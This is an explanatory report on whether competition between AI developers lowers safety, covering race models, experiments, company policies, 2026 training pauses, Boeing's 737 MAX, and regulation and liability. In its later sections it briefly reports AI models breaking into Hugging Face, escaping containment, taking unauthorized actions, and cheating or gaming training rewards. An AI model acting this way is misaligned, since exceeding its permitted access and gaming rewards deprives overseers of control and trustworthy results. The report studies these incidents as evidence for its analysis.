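In the middle row, as in the range from 37.5% to 60% in the two-developer game, both firms prefer pacing but neither can bring it about alone. In one example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader that slowed down against a rival committed to racing would earn 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once. That loss of about 1.5% is enough to keep the race going.

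In the model's pacing strategy, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may wait for it, but only if safety isn't too far behind, because during a long pause the leader forgoes profit while the existing technology remains dangerous. Once the firms are level, both advance with the threshold. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, the leader races forever. Firms that agree too late may therefore be unable to keep to an agreement that would have worked earlier.

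Secrecy also makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide a model for six months before releasing it, then with *g* = 0.5 it can secretly race and gain a lead worth three months of full-speed development before its rival notices. When the danger is moderate, the firms can keep pacing only if racing is discovered soon enough, so they can benefit from letting an outside evaluator report on unreleased models. When the danger is very high, they can pace however long discovery takes, and when it is very low, openness doesn't help.

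In the model, the safety threshold rises at the same speed however much the firms spend on safety. Everyone also knows where the threshold is, though real developers disagree about what level of capability is safe. The model has only two firms, so it does not show whether cooperation would hold among five. On the other hand, the only cost of a disaster in the model is lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier if they cared about the harm to others.

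### How much of the hurry comes from the contest?

Even a developer with no rivals would want its profits soon. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates that impatience from the pressures that rivals add. Its model has three labs and covers the same period of AI development as Gan's single-developer model. Each lab decides how much of its compute to put into capability research. Half the industry's eventual value goes to one winner, and a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

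In the main case, the labs put 50% of their compute into capability research. The period again lasts 18 months, with the same assumed 75% probability of catastrophe. If the labs followed a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the probability would fall to 6%.

Gan measures total danger by a number *H*, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so an *H* of 1.39 gives 75%. Slowing down allows more safety research before each advance, which usually lowers *H*. A lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers *H* by enough to outweigh three reasons to hurry:

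| Reason to hurry | Racing lab: required cut in *H* | Common rule: required cut in *H* |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Shared danger | 0.50% | – |
| Contest for the prize | 7.5% | – |
| Total | 8.3% | 0.25% |

Money now is worth more than money later, and the model discounts later money by 3% a year. A month's delay would therefore have to reduce the danger by 0.25% to be worthwhile for a lab that received the whole safety benefit. But two-thirds of that benefit goes to the lab's rivals, while the lab bears the whole loss from its delay, so it requires a reduction of 0.75%. The contest between labs matters most. A month's head start raises a lab's expected payoff by about 2.5%, and because the lab gets only a third of the safety benefit from waiting, the danger must fall by a further 7.5%.

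The share of the problem that the contest causes depends on which of the two pressures is removed first, because they multiply each other. If the prize stopped depending on speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If each lab instead began by counting all the danger that its own research creates, the probability would fall to 33%, and removing the contest after that would account for only 39% of the improvement. The contest's average share over both orders is 65%, but it drops to 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

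The size of the contest effect also depends largely on Gan's assumption that racing labs put half their compute into capability research. Gan then worked out how strong the contest must be to explain that share. Discounting and shared danger explain only 0.75% of the 8.3%, so the model attributes the rest to the contest. Some of it might instead come from optimism about the risk, eagerness to make discoveries or a wish to cure diseases sooner. The model also leaves out income from customers and fixes safety research at 5% of compute.

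With those assumptions, the number of labs has a large effect:

| Labs | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95%, the maximum | 14.6 months | 81% |

Here the total danger at a given speed stays the same however many labs there are. If each extra lab adds its own danger instead, labs may slow down as more of them join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

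One lab's restraint helps much less than a rule that applies to every lab. If one lab almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same restriction on all three would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful that a credible promise by one firm would lead its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals may even speed up in response to a small slowdown if the prize is small compared with what every surviving lab earns.

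Sharing research can eliminate the pressure to cut safety. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, each lab's research would advance all of them together, and none could get ahead. The labs would then slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan treats this as an ideal, since real publications come late, leave things out and reach foreign rivals. The result also suggests another drawback of secrecy, which is that it preserves the lead that makes racing worthwhile.

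### Why cheaper safety may not reduce risk

An improvement in safety can lead developers to go faster. Suppose that hurrying carries a 70% risk of disaster in the two-developer game, so both developers are careful and there is no disaster. Researchers then discover a technique that halves the risk to 35%. Each developer now does better by hurrying, whatever the rival does, so both hurry and the probability of disaster rises from zero to 35%. A second discovery that cuts the risk to 10% would make them safer, because they are already hurrying, but they would still be in more danger than before the first discovery.

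Stafford and colleagues found the same effect, which they call risk compensation, in their model of states. Making a powerful version of a technology safer can tempt states to use it when they would otherwise choose a weaker version or wait. Once the technology is safe enough, further improvements always reduce the danger. Bitter enemies reach that point sooner because they are willing to use the powerful version while it is still quite risky.

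In Gan's model, developers respond to better safety research by racing faster, which cancels only part of the gain. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, the labs raise their capability research from 50% to 61% of compute, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%. It would have fallen to 63% if they had kept the same speed. With larger improvements, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. If every lab had to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of compute, the labs would take the extra compute from customers, put 75% into capability research and still face a 54% probability of catastrophe.

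Fudenberg and Koh get a more encouraging result, in which faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. In their model, this progress raises the speed at which firms can advance without danger, so a firm that holds back gives up less. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the risk above the threshold is constant, the hazard needed to make pacing possible falls from 0.5 to 0.1. But firms that expect each other to race may keep racing even when they would give up little by pacing.

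The two-developer game shows the same contrast. With a 20% risk of disaster, both developers choose to be fast. Suppose a new technique leaves that risk unchanged but speeds up careful work, so that a fast developer beats a careful one only 55% of the time instead of 80%. Each developer now does better by being careful, whatever its rival does. It gets 50 rather than 44 against a careful rival, and 45 rather than 40 against a fast one. Both therefore choose to be careful, which removes the danger.

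A lower alignment tax therefore helps most when it reduces the time or capability that a careful developer gives up. If a technique mainly makes rushing less dangerous, developers are more likely to respond by moving faster, which offsets some of the benefit. Many techniques do both. In Redwood Research's model of a safety budget, a developer is assumed to put resources saved on monitoring into another safeguard, but a developer in a race may use them to launch earlier.

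### Where the models agree, and where they don't

In all these models, developers can end up taking more risk than they would jointly choose, even when they all understand the danger. In most of the models that vary how much a small lead matters, the race is more dangerous when a small lead is decisive. In Gan's model, halving the importance of a small lead lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

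The two models differ on whether extreme danger stops a race. Fudenberg and Koh's firms slow down when the risk is high enough, while Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' firms continue even when they expect to end up worse off. The results differ because of the number of firms. With two firms, a leader that slows down can remove much of the danger, at least until its rival catches up. In a crowded race, a firm that drops out faces nearly the same danger and loses its chance of the prize. A developer's belief that "someone else will build it anyway" can therefore sustain a race as much as the prize does.

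The models also differ on the effects of openness, largely because they treat time differently. When teams choose their level of safety only once, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, information mainly lets a leader see how thin its lead is. When firms can react to each other, they can use information to detect cheating and respond to it. AI developers release models every few months and can change their plans between releases, so the second case probably describes them better, unless one secret breakthrough could decide the race.

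Researchers disagree about the payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) denies that the contest is a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that supporters of racing overestimate the prize, and that racing increases the risks and makes opponents more likely to race. In the two-developer game, this would mean that *p* is above 37.5%, so a developer that expects its rival to be careful should be careful too. RAND's model of the choice whether to accelerate AI development suggests instead that incentives will continue to favour acceleration. The answer depends on how large the risk and the prize are, which mathematics can't settle.

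Most of these models also assume that safety slows a developer down and brings it no customers. If buyers reward safe products, competition can make developers more careful instead.

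## Does competition lower safety in practice?

Evidence on whether competition lowers safety comes from experiments in which people and language models play a simplified race, and from the record of how leading companies changed their safety rules as rivals advanced. This evidence is indirect, because nobody can observe whether a single AI developer without rivals would have taken more care.

### People in a simulated AI race

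Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each ran an imaginary company against one rival. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same moment. A safe move advanced a company by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. The unsafe move also earned more points straight away:

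| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A safe move earns | 1 | 0.6 |
| An unsafe move earns | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, or the two shared them if they were level. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything, with a probability of:

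maximum risk × share of its moves that were unsafe

The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A loser faced no setback and kept what it had earned in the rounds.

These rules reward a player for being slightly less safe than its rival. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always play safe get 59 points each. If one of them makes a single unsafe move, it wins the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, so it expects about 99 points. If both always play unsafe, each expects fewer than 7. With a maximum risk of 10%, two players who always play unsafe expect 61 points each, slightly more than two safe players, so unsafe play at that risk level does not necessarily leave anyone worse off.

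The researchers registered their main predictions in advance, and none of them held. People facing a 90% maximum risk played unsafe about as often as those facing 60%. Their taste for gambling, which a separate task measured, did not predict their moves either. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its members played unsafe more often than the other two groups, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the estimates point this way.)

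Further analysis found that the rival's last move best predicted a player's next move. The odds of a player choosing unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so, which would raise a 50% chance of playing unsafe to about 70%.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had played safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This effect was barely statistically significant in one of the two full analyses and not significant in the other. The same estimates imply that after a round in which both had played unsafe, the leading player was, if anything, more likely than the trailing player to play unsafe again. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, so confirming the effect of falling behind would require a new experiment.

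Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can show how people respond to a competitor's moves, but not whether they would have acted more safely without one.

### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared seven language models with the human players in the same two-player game. Most of the models were small, inexpensive versions.

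| Player | Unsafe moves in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human average, but people responded mainly to the rival's last move, while no single factor predicted GPT-5.4-nano's choices well. People also varied more. A computer program sorted the games into eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among the human players, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fit one of two.

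In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it led, as the title of the human study would suggest. But when the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the order reversed, and the model played unsafe 50% of the time when it was last and 63% when it led. Unsafe play did not rise steadily as Pham and colleagues added companies.

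A model can also produce plausible moves without following the game. In one test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small older model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues did not run this full test on the seven models in the table, so it is unclear whether those models understood what they were risking.

Results like these are weak evidence about how often a company would cut safety. A company's board has months to decide, can consult lawyers and engineers, and has a reputation to protect. The players also bore the whole setback, so they had more reason to be careful than a company whose accidents mostly harm outsiders. The human experiment does support one part of the theory of racing, that one developer's choice can influence its rival's. This included safe choices, as people were also more likely to switch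 to safe development after their rival played safe.

### Safety policies that mention rivals

Companies have written this kind of response into their own rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards a model needs before release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) states that OpenAI may adjust these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards more protective, which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

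OpenAI justified the clause by saying that the frontier landscape can shift. Strict safeguards do prevent less harm once attackers can use a rival's unprotected model. Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause. One danger is that small adjustments add up. Suppose four developers relax their rules in turn, and each raises the existing risk by 10%. The total risk rises by 46%, although each developer could describe its own contribution as minor. OpenAI's last condition limits this by preventing its safeguards from falling below the rival's, but it offers little protection if the rival is careless enough.

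Anthropic made a larger change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic replaced that commitment on February 24, 2026. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a report in *TIME*, it now promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts and to delay development only in limited circumstances. The *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, and *Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, keeps that appendix.

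Anthropic openly cited competition as a reason for changing its safety policy. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic wrote in the new policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Another reason was that the old policy had a binary trigger. Semafor reports that it required the company to stop training at a certain threshold unless it could be sure of safety, and that the new policy allows more flexible responses.

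This is the clearest documented case of a developer weakening a safety commitment because of its rivals. Anthropic argues that pausing alone would have made the world less safe, but that is much harder to establish. In Gan's model of three labs, one lab's restraint reduced the danger, though only by about a quarter as much as the same restraint by all three. A lone pause would make the world less safe only if losing the careful developer's influence and research added more danger than its restraint removed. Anthropic may be right that it would, but it profits from that conclusion.

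Evidence about shorter testing is less direct. The Decoder mentions reports from around April 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI said at the time that it could improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. Automation can fit the same tests into fewer days, so a shorter review isn't necessarily weaker, but it does leave less time for people to look for dangers that nobody has written a test for. OpenAI's explanation also doesn't cover why it wanted to release models so often. Competition is an obvious possible reason.

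In 2026 Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had tested its earlier models, examine Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The refusal reduced outside scrutiny, but it is not evidence that competition was the motive.

### When developers accepted delay

Both companies also slowed their own work in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describe several delays.

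| Developer | What it delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18 |
| Anthropic | All changes to the tasks it uses for reinforcement learning | About a month from April |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning tasks for unreleased models | Several weeks; some still paused on August 31 |
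| Anthropic | Most new product features | From April; most teams had finished their security work by early summer |

OpenAI paused frontier model training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. It wrote that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers, compared with about 1% for Anthropic's newest filter in ordinary use. 刘 (2026) reported in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected to release new models soon but said that the pause would affect later ones.

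OpenAI was under commercial pressure at the time. According to accounts cited in the same report, its revenue grew from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion, and some of OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed. OpenAI still stopped training, which suggests that falling behind does not always make a developer less careful. Some readers quoted in the report suspected that OpenAI was using safety as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. OpenAI's detailed list of new controls makes that less likely, but outsiders could not check.

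Anthropic's freeze in April is better evidence of voluntary restraint because it came before the summer's incidents. The company had been producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and during the freeze it found problems in more than 10% of those in use, including some that let a model earn rewards by cheating. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. In February it had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards. Some of this work probably improved the product, but the company gave up months of work on new features.

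The later pauses followed public accidents. They show that developers can stop when the danger is concrete and embarrassing, but they are weaker evidence that developers would stop for a predicted danger. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), welcomed the pauses but wanted predictable slowing that outsiders can verify instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". OpenAI paused training again in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

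All these delays lasted weeks or a few months. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. It also reports that critics expect the pressure to earn that money back to outweigh safety. The pauses of 2026 don't refute these critics, because no frontier developer has yet accepted a delay long enough to lose its competitive position.

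### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's development of the 737 MAX airliner is a case in which investigators later obtained the internal records. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that used about 15% less fuel. The following July, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but it could deliver a 737 with new engines sooner, and it launched that plane as the 737 MAX in August 2011.

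Airlines wanted their 737 pilots to switch to the MAX without training in a flight simulator, which costs money and takes pilots off the schedule. Boeing made this a design goal. A US House committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required simulator training. Southwest first ordered 150 MAX jets, so the requirement would have cost Boeing $150 million on that order alone.

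The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher. In some steep manoeuvres, this made the nose tend to rise more than on the older 737. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically, so that the MAX would handle like the older aircraft. Boeing first let MCAS move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and let a single sensor trigger it. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more training. The company left it out of the pilots' manual, and pilots prepared for the MAX with a short course on a computer or tablet.

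Faulty sensor readings set off the MCAS software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months in the United States and then required simulator training after all. By January 2020 Boeing put its costs at more than $18 billion. At a cost of only the $150 million, simulator training and open information about MCAS would have been worth it to Boeing if they cut the chance of such a disaster by about 0.8 percentage points. Boeing might also have lost orders to Airbus, so the cost of caution was higher.

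The case shows how competition to meet customers' demands can make a design less safe, even though no airline asked for a less safe aircraft. Similarly, businesses that buy AI ask for fewer refusals and quicker answers, and a developer may weaken a safeguard to provide them.

Competition doesn't fully explain the crashes, though. Airbus competed in the same market but did not need software like MCAS, because the A320 stands higher and had room for bigger engines. Boeing could also have kept the new engines while using two sensors and telling pilots about MCAS.

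The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Most AI developers don't need a regulator's approval, whereas Boeing needed it for both the aircraft and the pilot training. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its employees had deceived the regulator about MCAS. After the crashes, investigators could recover the flight recorders and find the cause, and regulators could ground every MAX. A harmful use of AI may be hard to trace, and nobody can recall weights that a developer has published. Boeing and Airbus were also competing in a mature market, where coming second would have lost Boeing sales but would not have given Airbus a permanent lead. AI developers who believe that the first to build very powerful AI wins everything could feel much stronger pressure.

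### When competition rewards safety

Boeing's $18 billion loss also suggests why competition might improve safety. A company that customers blame for an accident loses business to its rivals. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this for ordinary AI failures, such as toxic language or unqualified advice.

In Tsoy's model, one supplier provides an AI model to several competing businesses, for example travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency pays for it in lost reputation or fines. Both the supplier and the agencies can reduce such failures by collecting more safety data and training the model on it. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is:

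*a* + *b* ÷ (safety data)^β

Here *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures how expensive failures are, and β how quickly extra data prevents them.

A safer agency has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its rivals. It ignores its rivals' losses when deciding how much to invest in safety, so it invests more than would maximise the industry's total profit. With five agencies selling fairly similar services (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β = 1, each aims for about 53% more safety data than a jointly owned industry would choose. Competition therefore lowers the agencies' combined profit and gives customers a safer product.

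More competitors don't always bring more safety, however. Extra rivals also reduce each agency's sales, which reduces the money it saves by preventing failures. In the same example, going from two agencies to five lowers the amount of safety data each aims for by about 17%.

The supplier, by contrast, does too little safety work, because the work benefits every agency and the supplier recovers only part of that benefit through the fees it negotiates. Suppose it captures half of the gain, and its data fits the agencies' tasks imperfectly, so that it needs four times as much data to double the effect. As long as the agencies also do some safety training of their own, the supplier collects only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry.

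A frontier developer corresponds to the supplier in Tsoy's model, so the encouraging half of the result applies mainly to the developer's business customers. The model has only one supplier and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. It also assumes that sellers suffer when their product fails, which is reasonable when the product gives bad travel advice but much less reasonable when the failure leads to an attack on strangers.

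*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, models when two competing firms release a technology that may be unsafe. Each firm can release now or spend a first period on private tests, which may give misleading results. Releasing now reveals whether the technology is safe and wins the firm a larger share of the market. If the technology is unsafe, society suffers a disaster, and the firm pays only part of the cost and withdraws the product.

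Competition can then cause either haste or delay. When being first brings a large advantage, both firms may release too early. But if their technologies are similar, each can also learn from the other's release for nothing, and may prefer to wait. Suppose that releasing now costs a firm 2 on average in the first period, and that there is an 80% chance the technology is safe, in which case each firm later earns 20. If both release now, each expects:

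0.8 × 20 − 2 = 14

A firm that waits while its rival releases avoids the early loss. If latecomers still earn 18 from a safe technology, waiting is worth 0.8 × 18 = 14.4, so the firm waits. If latecomers earn only 10, waiting is worth 8, so the firm releases now.

Choi and colleagues call this delay "insufficient entry" because the firms would earn more together if both released early. But the delay may be welcome when a disaster would do great harm, because society is then usually better off if neither firm releases in the first period. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the firms go from releasing too early to waiting for each other, and finally to waiting whether or not they compete. Similar technologies let firms learn from each other, but they also make a race more likely when the advantage of being first is large.

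A firm with no competitor can also be careless in this model. Its incentives match society's only if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. If a monopolist would bear a tenth of the harm from a disaster but earns a third of the value its product creates, it will release too soon. The Toulouse model also assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does more harm, which may not hold for an AI that has spread beyond its developer's control.

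### The race to the top

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks developers can use competition to improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is workable and benefits from it, which pushes its rivals to do the same. He accepts that commercial competition also causes a race to the bottom, and presents his strategy as a way to counteract it.

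Amodei's main example is hiring. Many recruits have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few do, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because skilled researchers are scarce. But Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies, and a company can become interested in a practice without committing resources to it. Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 was the kind of loss that should get a company's attention, yet OpenAI dissolved his safety team.

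Employees had more visible influence in the summer of 2026. Nolan reports that more than 1,100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours, and some people in the industry credited it with the training pauses. But the accidents happened before the letter and gave the companies a separate reason to pause.

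The way the companies announced their pauses fits Amodei's idea better, because the two rivals were competing to look careful. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might require one. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that less than two weeks later, Anthropic revealed it had paused some training too. Anthropic had begun its pauses after the July incidents, so OpenAI's announcement may have affected what Anthropic disclosed more than what it did.

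Amodei says only that a similar dynamic sometimes exists with customers. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in revenue shows that a company known for safety can win a large market, but customers may have chosen Claude for its programming ability rather than its safety. Customers pushed for fewer restrictions where their influence is easier to see, as with the biology filter in Claude Fable 5. Amodei also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, as when it withheld Mythos Preview from general sale, but the essay gives no figures for these sacrifices.

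The companies' safety policies provide a test that doesn't depend on Amodei's recollections. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A race to the top would produce that order, although governments were also pressing developers for such policies at international summits at the time. Then OpenAI added its clause about rivals in 2025, and Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training in 2026. Rivals copied the practice of publishing a policy, which costs little and is easy for recruits and journalists to see. Anthropic's pledge would have cost far more to keep, and competition helped persuade the company to give it up.

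## What could make developers pay for more safety?

Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause partly because its rivals had not made the same pledge. Governments can impose the same duties on every developer, make developers pay for the harm they cause, or fund some of the safety work. Developers can also agree to slow down together, and regulators can limit the compute used to make models more capable.

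### Binding rules

Rules address the race by removing the advantage of carelessness. In the earlier two-developer game with a 20% risk of disaster, a developer gained 14 by hurrying against a careful rival and 20 against a hurrying one. If hurrying also brought an expected penalty of more than 20, each developer would do better to be careful, whatever its rival did, and both would expect 50 instead of 40. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so if inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine must exceed 40.

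In December 2026, frontier developers faced two binding laws and one voluntary accord:

| | EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | California's SB 53 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Binding since August 2025 | Binding since January 2026 | Voluntary; signed in September 2026 |
| Who has the most duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations | Developers with a model above 10^26 operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | The six companies that signed |
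| Main duties | Document the model and summarise its training data; test for and reduce severe risks; secure the model; report serious incidents | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and oversight by independent directors |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | None |

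Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump called the accord morally binding, but that it creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

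*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a description of the accord as "nonbinding". The accord is still easier to check than OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute, which outsiders could never verify, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has an auditor.

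The possible fines under the two laws differ greatly. A $1 million fine would hardly affect the decision in the earlier invented example, where 60 days of testing cost $120 million in revenue, but the European fine could. If Anthropic earned revenue all year at its third-quarter 2026 rate, it would take in about $68 billion, and the largest fine would be about $2 billion. A 10% chance of paying that fine is an expected cost of $200 million, which is more than the revenue lost to testing.

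SB 53 leaves the content of a safety framework largely to the developer. A company that breaks its own published rules can face a fine, but it may weaken those rules if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The law therefore makes developers more likely to keep their safety promises, but it does not require them to make expensive ones.

### What compliance costs, and who can afford it

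Public estimates of compliance costs are mostly for smaller systems. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with its draft AI Act would cost €6,000–7,000 for a typical high-risk AI system worth €170,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification. Those figures don't cover general-purpose models, which legislators added to the Act later.

As a rough, invented example, suppose a frontier developer employs 40 people at $500,000 a year each to write the reports and run the required assessments, and pays outside evaluators another $10 million a year. The total would be $30 million a year, or about 0.04% of revenue for a developer that brings in $68 billion and 6% for one that brings in $500 million. This estimate excludes the cost of any delay, which could be far higher.

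The main objection to safety rules is that such fixed costs burden small companies. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Amodei's warnings conveniently hurt his competitors. The usual reply is to exempt companies that are not at the frontier. Lawfare notes that Amodei repeatedly calls for lighter rules for smaller companies, and both SB 53 and the EU's extra duties use thresholds. This answers the objection for most start-ups, but it helps less for a company that grows just past a threshold. A fixed threshold will also miss dangerous models if developers learn to build them with less compute.

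David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, raises a different objection. He said online that an AI agency would be "a DMV for AI", after the US offices that issue driving licences, and predicted long queues for testing and a handicap against China (Fortune, 2026). Neither SB 53 nor the European rules for general-purpose models require approval before release, so they don't create such queues. A licensing system could, particularly if the agency had too few testers. The concern about China applies to any rule that slows American developers but not Chinese ones.

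### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a developer pay for harm to outsiders. Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability applies even if the developer was careful, so the developer has a reason to look for precautions a court might not have thought of. A revised EU directive, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, extends strict liability for defective products to software, including AI. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and destroyed data.

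*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that companies should pay for harm they cause by not taking reasonable care, and that obeying a safety law should not protect them from lawsuits. Both men think liability is necessary but insufficient. One reason is that a company can't lose more than it is worth. In the earlier example, the $100 billion developer therefore stood to gain only $100 million from a safeguard that cost $300 million, although the safeguard was worth $1 billion to society.

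Compulsory insurance can narrow that gap. Suppose the law required this developer to hold $200 billion of cover, and the insurer set its premium according to the risk. The safeguard lowers the chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points, so the yearly premium would fall by:

0.1% × $200 billion = $200 million

Counting the $100 million in protection for its own shareholders, the developer would break even. If the cover were slightly larger, the developer would choose the safeguard for financial reasons alone.

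Developers would struggle to find anyone to sell them $200 billion of cover. Nuclear plant operators in the United States pool some of their risk. Each buys about $500 million of private insurance, and all of them must contribute if an accident at any plant costs more. The total is around $16 billion, less than a tenth of what the AI developer in the example would need. Even so, a similar pool for AI would give each developer a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety, because it would have to help pay for their accidents.

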